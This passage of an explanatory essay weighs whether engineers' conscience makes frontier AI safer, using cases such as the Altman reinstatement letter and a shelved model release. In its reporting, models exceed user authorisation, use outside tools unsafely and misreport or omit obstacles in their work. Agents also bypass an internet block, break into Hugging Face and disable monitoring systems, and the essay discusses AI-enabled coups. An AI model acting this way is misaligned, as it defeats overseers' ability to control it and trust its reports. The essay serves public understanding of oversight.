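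Junior staff could still become scapegoats. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, many finance chiefs ask the managers below them to sign certificates too, which shares out both the checking and the blame. An AI law could let executives collect such certificates but not use them as a complete defence. The lack of agreed standards is as much a problem here as for licensing, so a law could start by requiring basic steps, such as having a named person answer every alert.

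Engineers should face punishment for faking a test, deleting records or knowingly helping to deceive a regulator, as Liang and Schmidt did, but not for an honest misjudgement about a system that nobody fully understands. An engineer whose manager tells her to skip a required test should object in writing and ask for a written instruction. If she believes the instruction is illegal and obeys anyway, California's Labor Code does not require her employer to cover her resulting losses.

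## Does individual conscience make frontier AI safer?

Engineers rarely face legal action for helping to build a dangerous model, so what they do about the danger depends mostly on their conscience. Some critics think relying on conscience makes nobody safer and distracts from what companies and governments should do. Others reply that staff have forced companies to change course when nobody else could.

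### Conscience as a distraction

Critics mainly object that talk of conscience puts the duty on the wrong people. An engineer who resigns delays her company by a few hours, whereas a chief executive can cancel a training run and a legislature can ban training runs at every company. The experts who rated responsibility for AI risks gave high scores to developers and governments. But the public can spend a week discussing whether Jacob Coxon should have kept his OpenAI shares while no executive has to explain why the next training run is going ahead.

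Conscience can also leave a company with a smaller share of cautious researchers, by leading them to quit. Suppose half of a company's researchers worry about catastrophe, and 20% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of the others. If new recruits have the same mix of views as the remaining staff, the worried researchers' share will fall to 36% after five years, even if no manager tries to push them out.

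Worried people who stay can improve the company's reputation, because an employer full of researchers who fear extinction looks careful, whatever it builds. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the frontier companies had all adopted the "more anodyne" word "pacing" by August and had backed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. This required little of them, because the letter asked Washington to act.

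Finally, competition can undo whatever the staff of one company achieve, as it did when other contractors took over Google's work on Project Maven.

### Conscience as a safeguard

Defenders of conscience start from the fact that companies depend on people who are hard to replace. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and attributed their successes to a shared culture and the bargaining power that comes from scarce talent. Wiblin thinks pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, partly because companies are scared that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys". If he is right, many of the successes are invisible, since a manager who drops a plan because the team would hate it leaves no record.

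Insiders also see dangers first, and lawmakers can't write a rule against a danger until somebody has noticed it. Some of OpenAI's staff saw dangers two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni co-led a paper arguing that companies should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, according to the Hindustan Times. That was a year before the dispute that preceded their dismissal.

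The people who objected have also built some of the institutions the critics prefer. Atomic scientists campaigned for civilian control of nuclear energy and started the Pugwash conferences, and the biologists' voluntary halt of 1974 led to conditions on research grants. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, set up METR, which investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. Neither left in public protest, but both took what they had learned at the company to organisations that could examine it from outside.

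Each side can pick its examples. Four recent cases test them better, provided one asks what would have happened anyway.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors ran a non-profit that controlled the company, and their duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the letter.

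The staff probably decided the outcome. Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, but they had no votes on the board, which had already appointed a replacement. The directors could have held out against the investors, but they couldn't run the company without its employees.

No later campaign by AI staff has come close to this, and the circumstances were unusually favourable. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so employees could easily carry out their threat to leave. The dispute had also endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so both loyalty and financial interest gave them reason to join. An engineer who wants to stop a training run is asking colleagues to give up money because of a danger that many of them doubt. In July 2026, only about 3% of the people who listed OpenAI as their employer signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a much milder text.

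The letter also weakened a formal check on the company, because any director who now considers dismissing a chief executive for recklessness knows that the staff may reverse the decision within days. A later review by a law firm concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not over product safety, so the staff weren't opposing a decision made on safety grounds.

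### Anthropic's promise to pause

A written company promise spares careful employees from having to win the same argument every year. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

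No large group of employees seems to have protested in public when Anthropic dropped the promise. This is awkward for people who see conscience as a safeguard, because the promise concerned catastrophic risk and Anthropic's staff seem the most worried about it of any company's. Some may have objected internally, and others may have agreed with the change. Coxon joined a few months later because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, which suggests that the company could drop the promise and still attract people who cared about it.

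Keeping the promise might not have changed much. Anthropic does not seem to have paused development under it, and even if staff had saved it, managers could have judged their safeguards adequate whenever a rival was close. Anyone who takes a job because of a promise is also better off knowing that the company doesn't intend to keep it.

### The shelved release

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised.

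Nobody had to rebel to get this result. The people whose job was to test the model reported what they found, and managers listened, unlike those at Boeing and Thiokol. But OpenAI might well have held the release back even if nobody on the safety team had cared about catastrophic risk. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work is a poor product, especially for businesses that want to leave it unsupervised. OpenAI had also disclosed another escape only days earlier and had paused training of its most capable models.

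The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks after the cancellation and a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading. By then OpenAI had cut off its models' internet access and resumed training, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's safety document, the new model more often leaves out obstacles it met when it describes its work. That resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, though the earlier model may have been much worse. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause. The testers secured a useful delay but did not decide how long it lasted.

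### Models that staff don't want to release

In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit first. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many researchers share these views.

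Neither company has announced that it will stop. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. Both companies had other reasons for caution, including investigations, lawsuits and customers who don't want an agent breaking into their systems. The clearest effect of the employees' warnings so far has been in Congress, where Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

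Preventing a release may also be the wrong goal. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype, and companies can use unreleased models to do AI research, which is how recursive self-improvement would begin. An Anthropic mathematician has already used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. If employees prevent releases but not training, the public will know less about the most dangerous models while the companies continue to use them. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Employees who fear losing control of a model should therefore care more about who may use it inside the company than about when it is released.

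### When companies need fewer researchers

Refusing to work has an effect only while a company needs people to do the work. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is rough. According to Infobae, OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first public model with a "High" ability to help improve AI systems.

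Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the political version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can do their jobs, a small group could seize power without them. The same reasoning applies to a company whose leaders want to go faster than their staff would like.

If half of a company's researchers refused to work on its next model and its AI systems carried on without them, the effect would depend on how much of the research people had been doing. The company would lose half its research if people had been doing all of it, 37% if AI had been doing 26%, and only 5% if AI had been doing 90%.

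This calculation probably exaggerates how fast staff are losing influence, because somebody still has to supervise the AI systems. If ten people oversee AI that does 90% of the research, those ten could stop nearly everything by refusing together. Bargaining power may therefore pass to a few senior people before it disappears. These people are likely to have been chosen by managers and to own a lot of shares, so they may be less inclined to use that power. When the company trusts AI to supervise AI, it won't need them either. Researchers who fear recursive self-improvement would then lose their influence just as that danger arrived.

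A company could train its AI systems to refuse dangerous orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to make their models refuse to help with coups. But the company decides what its models refuse, and OpenAI weakened its models' refusals for the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A law that required a named engineer's signature on each large training run would be a more reliable check, because the company would need that person's agreement even if people did little of the research.

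### What gives a warning its effect

Some safety measures work only if a person speaks up or steps in. Others would still work if everyone at the company kept quiet.

| Measure | Does it depend on someone's conscience? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator who takes reports from staff | Yes | May have no power over legal work |
| Authority for staff to stop a test | Yes | Staff may let the test continue |
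| Outside evaluators | Partly, since they can also run their own tests | The company controls what they see |
| Monitoring that halts a model automatically | No | A capable model may get round it |
| One limit on development for all companies | No | Somebody has to check for hidden work |

California's Attorney General may have no power to stop a legal training run, however good the warning. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in autumn 2026 would have created such a power, but Wiblin argues that it would have been very hard to use. The Commerce Secretary would have had to persuade a single federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less drastic would work. Any order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of extinction within a year would have been enough to get one.

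Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving wide discretion to an administration that has been hostile to it. He suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the court as well, so that one official's refusal would not be final. He also urges Anthropic's employees to object to the draft. After criticism online, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but the new version apparently would not let states halt training themselves.

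Outside evaluators can pursue warnings that managers have ignored, but they get much of their information from staff. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI has tried embedding researchers from METR and Redwood Research to assess its safety systems. METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to the Hindustan Times.

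Staff seem to be gaining authority to stop work. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An automatic halt would have removed most of that delay. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which monitors its models and can stop them. The company has also disclosed two cases in which models disabled monitoring systems while working, so someone needs to test automatic measures too.

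A limit that applied to every company would deal best with competition, because no company would fall behind by obeying it. It would not depend on any engineer's willingness to resign. Inspectors would still have trouble finding research run on hidden computers, and the engineers who maintained those computers would be most likely to know about it.
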